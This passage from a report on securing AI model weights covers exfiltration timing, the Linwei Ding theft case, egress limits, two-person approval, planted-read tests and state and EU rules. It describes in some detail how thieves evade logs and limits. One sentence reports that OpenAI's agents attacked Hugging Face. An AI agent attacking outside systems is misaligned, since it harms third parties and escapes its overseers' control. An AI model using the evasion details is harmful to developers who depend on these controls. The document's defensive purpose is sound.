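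If the company reviews its logs once a day, an intruder who starts copying just after a review goes unnoticed for 24 hours. If the company then takes four hours to respond, the copying can continue for 28 hours. The table compares this worst case with a person stopping the transfer after 15 minutes and software blocking it after 10 seconds.

| Bandwidth | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share taken in 28 hours | Share taken in 15 minutes | Share taken in 10 seconds |
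|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | All | All | 1.3% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | All | 11% | 0.1% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | All | 1.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 13% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Daily review interrupts only the slowest copy, after the thief has taken about 13% of the file. The 15-minute column is optimistic because it assumes an immediate alert and a responder with the authority to act. On 19 July, OpenAI took its first steps five and a half hours after an alert. At 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy a quarter of the terabyte in that time.

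A developer can also use the formula to choose a bandwidth limit:

highest safe bandwidth = acceptable share × size ÷ (time to notice + time to respond)

With the 28-hour delay, a thief can finish copying the weights at any rate above about 79 megabits a second. To lose no more than a tenth of them, the developer would need to limit transfers to about 8 megabits a second.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

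- **The thief has one channel.** A hundred machines, each limited to 10 megabits a second, can together send a gigabit a second. The limit therefore has to cover all the traffic leaving the protected network.
- **The log shows the copying.** If the thief reads a copy of the weights on a disk that nobody logs, the time to notice has no upper bound.
- **The file stays the same size.** Cutting each number from 16 bits to four shrinks the terabyte to 250 gigabytes. At 10 megabits a second, the copy then takes 2.3 days instead of 9.3, and daily review stops it about halfway.
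- **The thief uses the full bandwidth.** At 1 megabit a second, the original file would take 93 days, but the traffic would be much harder to notice. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage, 122 days, is longer than that.
- **The data leaves over the network.** Someone who carries out a disk avoids the limit altogether.

A thief with 13% of a model's weights probably can't run the model, but might steal the rest later, so reviewers should add up transfers over weeks as well as days.

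### Linwei Ding's uploads at Google

Some thefts involve so little data that copying time hardly matters. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips and systems that train Google's models.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's security. Google required staff to use two-factor authentication, and a data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers. Google also logged uploads to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Software and analysts regularly checked sign-in and building access records for signs of malicious activity.

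Ding copied text from internal documents into Apple's Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection, perhaps because the new files no longer resembled the originals. The indictment gives this sequence:

| Date | What Ding did | What Google did |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded files to his first personal account | Recorded the activity but didn't discover the theft |
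| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files to a second account while in China | Detected this upload by 8 December |
| 8 December | Said he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Questioned him |
| 14 December | Booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January | Didn't know about the booking |
| 26 December | Resigned | Received his resignation |
| 29 December | Still had network access | Learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as a startup's chief executive, suspended his access and found the earlier uploads |

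The Wire China reports that a tip led to the discovery on 29 December. The discovery came 587 days after the first upload and almost eight months after the last one to that account. Google's records let investigators reconstruct the theft once they had a reason to look, but Ding had already had the files for months.

Google had a better chance on 8 December, when it already knew about one unauthorised upload. If it had searched Ding's earlier activity then, it could have found the rest three weeks sooner. Prosecutors presented evidence that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. That puts the download after his signed statement. An AI developer that confirms one unauthorised transfer should suspend the person's access and check everything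 they have sent out, as far back as the logs go.

The building records were also misleading, because a colleague scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December so that he appeared to be in the office while he was in China. Write-once storage would have preserved these false entries.

An egress limit designed to protect weights wouldn't have helped either. Courthouse News reports the government's final count as 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages. If each document were one megabyte, they would all pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection in about 17 minutes, and Ding spread his uploads over almost a year.

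Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal storage accounts would have stopped the method Ding used. Staff would lose a convenience, and a determined insider could still photograph the screen. The developer can also limit how many confidential documents each person can open, although Ding's job gave him a reason to read many of them.

### How the case ended

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria upheld the trade secret counts.

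On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for the seriousness of the theft. He also rejected home confinement, partly because it wouldn't deter others.

The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts against Ding, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October, the US State Department sanctioned his startup and four other Chinese companies.

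### The uses of a log after a theft

A log can show how much the thief took, though establishing this may take several attempts. In the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors alleged that Ding had taken more than 500 confidential files, a figure they raised to more than 1,000 the following year. A developer whose weights have leaked needs to know which model and version the thief has, because that determines whom it must warn and what the thief could do with the copy.

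The company also needs to know which credentials to cancel. It can close the account that read the weights, end its sessions and replace every secret the account could access. These steps may prevent the theft of the next model, even if they don't help with the stolen one.

Logs also provide evidence for dismissal or prosecution. A court will want to know who used the account and whether anyone could have altered the records. The separate storage and hash chains described earlier help show that the records are intact.

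Deterrence is harder to judge, since nobody knows how many engineers decided not to steal because they expected the company to catch them. Ding knew the security rules and still uploaded files for almost a year. A foreign intelligence officer who steals through an engineer's account from abroad has even less reason to fear an American court. Logging probably deters an ordinary employee more than a well-supported spy, and only if employees believe somebody reads the records.

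### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Because model weights are large, the limit makes them take longer to steal. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced "preliminary" egress limits with its release of Claude Opus 4. The limits are part of ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards that the company applies to models it considers potentially more dangerous.

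Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The egress controls restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model weights. If unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expects the limits on this flow to eventually be low enough that even an intruder who has compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone notices.

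The copying-time calculation supports the idea, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the limits or report how well they worked in tests. Anthropic also calls them preliminary and says it will keep improving them. The announcement is good evidence that a leading developer considers the method practical, but readers can learn little from it about how much protection the method gives.

A low limit on outbound data is hard to maintain for a popular AI service. RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online almost constantly, which restricts how far a developer can isolate them. Their answers also use bandwidth. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits a second. At that rate, sending a terabyte takes 69 hours.

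A thief couldn't use all of that capacity without customers noticing that their answers had disappeared. But a thief who hid weight data in a tenth of the traffic could take the weights in 29 days. An egress limit set just above normal use wouldn't stop this, so a limit on total output may not be enough on its own. Still, 29 days gives defenders far more chances to catch the theft than 13 minutes would. The developer can also give each route its own limit and check that the answer servers send only text of a plausible length.

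Weights sometimes have to leave for legitimate reasons, such as a move to another data centre. These transfers need a separate route with approved destinations and a higher limit. An intruder will try to use that route, so a second person should approve each transfer.

The controls also take work to set up, because the developer first has to find out what normally leaves the network. Backups, software updates and researchers' downloads can all trigger a new limit. Anthropic reports that having to understand and govern how data left its systems improved its ability to detect and respond to incidents.

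As with the log account, the people who run the training cluster shouldn't have administrator rights over the limit.

### Approval from a second person

Multi-party authorisation requires approval from at least one other person before a sensitive action runs. Anthropic includes two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its ASL-3 controls and describes it as an established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

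A request for a weight file might work like this:

1. An engineer names the file, the destination machine, the purpose and the length of time needed.
2. The system sends the request to an approver who had no part in making it.
3. The approver checks the details and signs them with their own security key.
4. The storage service verifies both people's approval and releases only that file to that machine.

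The storage service has to enforce the last step. If colleagues only agree in a chat message, an intruder with a valid session can skip that step and read the file directly.

Requiring a second person to approve reads stops an intruder who has stolen one engineer's session, and it forces an insider to deceive or recruit somebody else. For a training job, an approver can authorise the code, files and destination once, and the service can then allow the reads the job needs without further approval. Any change to the code should require new approval, or an intruder could alter an approved job.

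The approver is the weak point. If engineers make 20 requests a day, the approver sees about 5,000 over 250 working days a year. Quite possibly all of them are honest, so the approver may stop checking carefully, as people do after many false alarms. The approver may also readily do a colleague a favour that makes a security record false, as the person who scanned Ding's badge did. The approver should work outside the requester's team but know enough about the project to question an odd request.

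If each request takes three minutes to approve, 20 requests a day take the approver an hour. Staff may lose more time waiting for approval, especially if a training run fails at night while the approver is asleep. A developer can pay an on-call approver or allow an emergency exception. Any use of the exception should still require two people and immediately alert the security team, since an intruder can invent an emergency.

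### Interfaces that keep the weights inside

Most people who use a model need its answers, not its weight file. For this reason, RAND recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which let people use the weights without free access to read the whole file. For instance, a researcher testing a model for dangerous behaviour can send it prompts and receive text. The computer that runs the model loads the weights, and the researcher's account has no permission to open them.

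If 200 researchers can download the weights, an intruder needs only one of their sessions to steal them. Giving the researchers an interface instead, and letting only five administrators read the file directly, leaves the developer far fewer accounts to guard. It also makes the daily log review easier, because there are fewer direct reads to check.

Some researchers need more than the model's text output. They may study activations (the numbers a model calculates while it processes a prompt) or change parts of the weights to see what happens. The interface can run their code beside the model and return only the results. But if the code can return any data, a thief can write a short program that sends back the weights in pieces. The interface needs to limit the size of each result and the total data returned to each person.

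Building such an interface takes engineering time, and some experiments won't fit it. Researchers may then ask for an exception or keep their own copy of the model somewhere less secure. The developer should build the interface with the researchers who will use it, and remove their direct access only when the interface supports most of their work.

An intruder who takes over a researcher's account can still use the model through the interface. They could also collect many of its answers to train an imitation, which takes much more work than copying a file. The developer can end this access by closing the account.

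### Delays before code changes take effect

All of these controls depend on code and settings that somebody can edit. RAND's level 4 requires a delay, called time-buffered review, that gives reviewers time to find a harmful change before anyone can use it.

An intruder with an engineer's session might add their own server to the list of permitted destinations at 02:00. Without a delay, they could begin copying a few minutes later and, at 10 gigabits a second, have the terabyte before 02:20. A 48-hour delay lets the reviewer see the pending change the next morning and reject it. The delay is longer than the 28-hour worst case for daily review and response, so bandwidth no longer matters for this kind of attack.

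The delay doesn't help if the intruder already has permission to read the weights and send them out, or if reviewers don't understand the changes they are reviewing. An intruder might hide a harmful change in a routine update that affects hundreds of lines of code. Keeping the access code small and separate from the rest of the software makes such a change easier to find.

The main drawback of the delay is that it slows repairs. A fault in the access code could stop a training run and leave thousands of processors idle for two days while a correction waits. The company can let two senior people approve an urgent correction after a security engineer has read it. If staff use this exception every week, the delay no longer provides much protection.

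A developer below level 4 can start with a few settings that rarely change, such as the egress limits, the list of approvers and the logging settings for weight storage.

### Confidential computing

Encrypting a weight file protects it on disk, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. An administrator or intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing protects data while it is in use, with special hardware that isolates the program's memory from the operating system and encrypts data stored in ordinary memory chips.

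A developer could use it to run a model as follows:

1. The weight storage holds only an encrypted file. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. A machine starts the model software inside the protected area.
3. The hardware signs a statement describing the software it has loaded. This is another form of attestation, similar to the way a security key proves its model.
4. The key service compares the statement with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection to the protected area.
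5. The software decrypts the weights there and answers requests.

An intruder who steals the encrypted file can't run the model without the key. Even someone with administrator rights on the machine shouldn't be able to read the decrypted weights. This would reduce the risk from a cloud company's staff or an outside organisation running an installation.

The protection depends on the approved software as much as the hardware. If that software has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the hardware will still protect the flawed program. An intruder who can add a program to the approved list can request the key openly. Changes to the list therefore need a second person's approval and a delay.

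Researchers have also found ways to extract secrets from earlier hardware of this kind, sometimes with physical access to the machine. The developer has to install the manufacturer's fixes and reject machines that lack them, which the signed statement can help identify. Confidential computing can also slow programs down, and faults are harder to trace when engineers can't inspect memory. It works only on processors that support it, and a large model needs protection on every processor it uses and on the links between them.

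### The order in which to add them

A developer can begin by removing direct access from people who don't use it, which takes little effort. The developer can then build an interface for researchers who need to use the model but don't need the file itself, and require a second approval for the remaining direct reads. These steps reduce the number of legitimate transfers, which makes it easier to set a low egress limit later.

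The developer should measure outgoing traffic from the start, even if it isn't ready to block anything. Once it knows how much traffic normal work requires, it can lower the limit in stages until copying the weights would take long enough for its responders to have a realistic chance of stopping the theft. A small company that runs its own machines can adopt confidential computing later, but a developer should adopt it earlier if another organisation's staff administer the computers that hold its weights.

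## Testing both defences and judging a developer's claims

Every control described so far depends on settings that someone can change and on people who may stop paying attention. A developer can test its keys and log review by running authorised attacks on them and measuring the results. The pass marks below are suggestions, not an official standard.

### Four tests for security keys

The first test covers privileged accounts, which are those of identity provider administrators, help desk staff and anyone who can reach the weights or the code that handles them. The tester measures the share of these accounts that accept only a security key, and the developer passes only at 100%. A developer with 117 of 120 accounts compliant (97.5%) fails, because an attacker needs only one of the other three. The tester should take the list of accounts from the systems themselves, because a list based on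 personnel records would omit any account missing from them. Forgotten accounts are also the most likely to have an old password.

The second test counts all accounts in the company that still have a working fallback method. An identity provider can usually export the sign-in methods registered for each account. The export won't include a mail program with its own password or a recovery page on another service, so the tester should also pick accounts at random and try the old password, the old code, the recovery page and a device code. The pass mark is zero for privileged accounts. For other accounts, each exception needs a named owner and an end date. A count is more useful than a percentage, since 1% in a 1,000-person company still leaves ten accounts that an attacker could get into through a fallback.

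The third test is an authorised phishing exercise. A senior manager approves it in writing, and the tester builds a relay page on a look-alike domain, with software that discards each password immediately after trying it. The tester should count the sessions obtained, with a pass mark of zero. Phishing exercises often count clicks instead, which doesn't test the keys. At Cloudflare, three employees gave away their passwords and the attacker still couldn't sign in. The tester should also time how long it takes for someone to report the message, with ten minutes as a reasonable target for the first report.

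A score of zero can be misleading if few people get far enough to test the security key requirement. If 76 people receive the message and three enter a password, the exercise has tested the requirement only three times. To test it more often, the tester can ask volunteers with different laptops and browsers to complete every step on the fake page. The page should show some of them the false notice that passkeys are unavailable and ask others to enter a device code.

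For the fourth test, someone phones the help desk pretending to be an engineer who has lost both keys before a deadline. The help desk passes if it refuses the caller any reset, temporary password or new phone registration, and reports the call to the security team. Ten calls at different hours, including a few from someone claiming to be an executive, are much more informative than one. If a caller succeeds, the developer should fix the procedure rather than punish the person who answered, because punishment will lead staff to hide future mistakes.

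### A planted read of a dummy weight file

To test log review, the tester creates a file with the name, size and format of a real checkpoint but fills it with random numbers. The tester then opens the file from a real account, without an approved task, and times each step of the response. This differs from using a canary file, which is left for an intruder to open. The table shows invented results for 30 such reads, with times measured from the read.

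| Step | Evidence that it happened | Reads that got this far | Median time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A complete entry in the storage log | 30 | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Noticed | A rule or reviewer marks the read as unexplained | 29 | 6 minutes | 19 hours |
| Escalated | The on-call responder receives it | 28 | 11 minutes | 20 hours |
| Acted on | The tester's next attempt with the same credential fails | 26 | 24 minutes | 21 hours |

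A developer that checked only the first step would report a perfect score, although four of the 30 reads led to no action. The remedy depends on where the response stopped. An unnoticed read calls for a better rule or a closer daily review, while a read that someone noticed but didn't escalate suggests the reviewer was unsure of their authority.

The copying-time formula in the previous section sets the pass mark for the total time. At 100 megabits a second, an intruder could copy about 2% of a one-terabyte model during the median response time of 24 minutes, but about 95% during the slowest response, which took 21 hours. The developer should therefore judge itself by its slowest responses as well as the median.

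The tester should confirm the last step by trying to open another file. A ticket marked "account suspended" is weaker evidence, because existing access tokens may still work.

Reviewers should know that tests happen but not when. The tester should vary the account, time and route, with some reads using an AI agent's credential, some happening at weekends and some coming from the cluster's own disks. Someone who knows about the test must be reachable in case responders are about to stop a training run.

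Frequent tests can also teach staff that a strange read is probably harmless, much as OpenAI's responders let an approved test continue after the June 2026 alert. To avoid this, responders should suspend the credential used for each planted read before anyone tells them it was a test.

### How much 30 out of 30 proves

Suppose the team finds and acts on all 30 planted reads. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the team misses each read with probability m, and the reads are independent, the chance that it finds all n of them is (1 − m)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

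(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 reads, m is 9.5%, so a team that misses almost one theft in ten would still get a perfect score in one test series out of 20. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same value of m, unless there are very few tests.

| Tests | Highest plausible failure rate with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate with one failure |
|---|---|---|
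| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

In the invented results above, the team failed to act on four of 30 reads, or 13%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 28%. The same calculation works for response times. If all 30 responses took less than 15 minutes, up to about one in ten future responses could still take longer.

To show that it misses fewer than 1% of reads, a developer would need about 300 tests without a failure. At one test a day, that would take ten months, and by then the developer will have changed its rules, staff and storage. Thirty varied tests each quarter are a sensible compromise for most companies.

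The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real thefts and don't all depend on the same alert rule. If all 30 reads use one account and one storage folder, a single rule could catch every one, and the developer wouldn't learn whether its alerts catch disk copies. A skilled intruder will also try harder to hide than most testers do, so the real miss rate is probably higher than the measured one.

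The formula is more useful for testing people than for testing cryptography. After ten refusals by the help desk, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, and the next call may reach a tired or new employee. After three failed relay attempts, the formula gives 63%, but a browser makes the same domain check every time, so the fourth attempt will probably fail too. For keys, testing each combination of browser, device and sign-in page makes more sense than repeating one combination 300 times.

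Test results also go out of date as attackers improve. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' score on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. A developer should repeat the tests on a schedule and after any major change to its systems.

### Certificates, policy documents and proof of review

A policy document describes what staff should do. A security certificate records that an assessor found a company met a set of criteria within a defined scope, usually by checking samples. A developer could hold a certificate that covers its public service but not its weight storage. Even if the certificate covers weight storage, an assessor who asks only whether the company has a log review procedure won't learn whether anyone reviewed yesterday's logs.

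An auditor can get better evidence by repeating the review for 30 past dates, including weekends and holidays. The auditor takes the list of weight reads for those days directly from write-once storage, reviews them again, and compares the results with the outcomes the reviewer wrote down at the time. The search system's own log shows whether the reviewer opened the records that day. If all 30 dates check out, the reviewer could still have skipped up to about one day in ten.

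Genuine reviews tend to leave untidy records, with phone calls to engineers, corrected task entries and disagreements about whether a download was justified. A year of identical entries, all signed at 09:00 with "nothing found", should make an auditor suspicious. There may have been nothing to find, so the auditor has good reason to stage a read that the review should catch and check whether the next entry reports it.

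### Public statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

People outside a company rarely see evidence of this kind, so they have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish. OpenAI has made the clearest statement about staff keys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI rolls out passkeys for ChatGPT, partners with Yubico* quotes its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as saying that YubiKeys (Yubico's security keys) are "a standard part of how we protect OpenAI employees". He said this when the two companies announced a commercial partnership. The statement is good evidence that many employees have keys, but it doesn't specify what share of staff must use them or which fallback methods remain. OpenAI's own announcement that day set strict rules for customers' accounts but didn't describe how its staff sign in.

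OpenAI has given more detail about monitoring, mostly after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while Anthropic has described its egress limits and its two-person rule for access to weights.

Much of this report's evidence about Google comes from other parties. Cloudflare has mentioned that Google's staff use security keys, and prosecutors in the Ding case described Google's monitoring and two-factor authentication, which could mean anything from a text-message code to a security key. Both accounts concern Google as a whole, so they don't establish what its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, requires for access to model weights.

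Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and a board committee oversees decisions. The company also consults outside experts, but this doesn't amount to an audit. METR's investigation was independent, but it didn't cover OpenAI's own response.

Each of these claims would be easier to judge with a number beside it:

| Public claim | Result that would support it |
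|---|---|
| OpenAI: keys are standard for employees | The share of accounts that accept only a key, and the number with a fallback |
| OpenAI: teams pause an activity when they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes | Response times for planted alerts, including the slowest |
| Anthropic: two people must authorise access to weights | The outcome of attempts by one person to read a dummy weight file |
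| Anthropic: egress controls can block a suspicious transfer | How much of a dummy file left the network before the block |
| Prosecutors on Google: staff and software checked building records | How many planted false badge scans they found |

### Binding rules and official advice

Governments have begun to ask developers to describe their security and, in some cases, to have it checked by outsiders. Few of the documents mention security keys or log review.

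The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for complying with these duties. The security measures are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose chairs assumed when drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

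A company that signs the Code commits to defining which attackers, including insiders, it intends to stop, and to adopting a list of security measures or alternatives that achieve the same aims. The list includes multi-factor authentication but doesn't mention security keys or phishing resistance, so text-message codes would arguably qualify. Signatories should check at least every six months who and what is authorised to reach unreleased weights. They should also keep a register of every device and location that stores those weights, and set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage.

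The Code comes close to requiring log review. It calls for detection software on all networks and devices and a security team that monitors the alerts from individual machines. This monitoring could still miss an intruder with a valid credential, because reading a weight file may not trigger an alert on any machine. Signatories also commit to frequent red-teaming (authorised attacks on their own systems) where the risk justifies it. The Code calls for regular outside security reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but the company has considerable room to judge its own expertise adequate.

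Signatories describe their security measures in a report to the EU's AI Office, including how far those measures align with guidance such as RAND's 2024 framework. They also include any available reports from outside security reviewers. The AI Office may therefore learn much more than the public does.

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, gives more specific advice on sign-in. It recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for access to information and services, and two-person control over access to weights. It also advises organisations to respond to fraudulent sign-in attempts and be able to block a suspicious user immediately. It recommends storing logs so that nobody can change them, setting up alerts, and hiring outside experts for audits and penetration tests (authorised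 attempts to break in).

The NSA's advice isn't binding. The agency wrote it for organisations that run models built by others, so it applies more directly to a bank that installs a model on its own machines than to the developer that trained the model. Its logging section doesn't specify how often a person should read the records.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, does bind developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The framework duties mention neither security keys nor log review, so each company chooses its own methods.

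SB 53 still makes a published promise more credible, because it prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it implements its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Fines can reach $1 million, which is small for a large developer. The company may also redact details to protect its cybersecurity, and an outsider may need those details to judge its sign-in rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the California law and the EU Code in mind, covers security risk management, incident response and outside expert input.

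SB 53's incident-reporting rule also might not require a developer to report a stolen model if the thief hasn't yet harmed anyone. Under the rule, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a company's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the company's practices for ensuring that it implements the framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law the first in the US to require independent audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Each year, an auditor with no financial interest in the company must assess whether the company has substantially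 complied with the law.

The auditor can see unredacted material and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The law also exempts some information from public-records requests (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), so journalists may be unable to obtain the redacted parts.

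The audit's value will depend heavily on how specific the framework is. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes that auditors check a company against its own standards. An auditor could accept a policy and screenshots as evidence of "strong authentication and monitoring". If the company instead commits to requiring a security key for all weight access and having a named person review every read each day, the auditor can test both claims.

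Critics raised a related objection while the bill was before the legislature. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Senate Republican leader John Curran thought an early version would have let his next-door neighbour act as auditor. Lawmakers then clarified who could conduct audits, but the trade group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Agreed tests with pass marks would partly answer that objection. New York dropped a similar audit requirement from its own law.

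| Document | Force | Sign-in | Log review | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Multi-factor authentication; no mention of keys | A security team monitors alerts from machines | Outside reviews if internal expertise is inadequate |
| NSA guidance, 2024 | Advice | Phishing-resistant authentication | Logging and alerts, with no interval for review | Audits and penetration tests |
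| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Weight security in general | Weight security in general | The developer describes its use of third parties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from January 2028 | Weight security in general | Weight security in general | Annual independent audit |

### Estimates of current security levels

Without published test results, the best available view of the whole industry is informed opinion. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people trying to make RAND's level 5 protection possible for American laboratories. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. She thought a few might have started on level 4, while some were much lower.

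She presented this as her own estimate and said that no public source gives the levels. She talks to the companies, so she probably knows more than most outsiders, but she also leads a project whose case is stronger if current security is weak. The estimate is also more than a year old. If it was right, most laboratories had nearly completed the level at which RAND calls for hardware keys and a full access log, but were still working on the level at which people routinely monitor that access.

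Thiergart also said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A developer could detect every planted read in its central storage and still miss a theft from one of those machines, so the tester needs the full register of copies that the EU Code calls for.

Developers could replace some of this guesswork, without helping attackers much, by publishing the share of privileged accounts that accept only a hardware key, the number of planted reads, how many of those reads led to action, and the slowest response time. A poor result might attract intruders, so a developer could fix the problem first and publish the figure a few months later. Someone outside the company should choose the planted reads, because a team that wants a good score has an incentive to make them easy to find.
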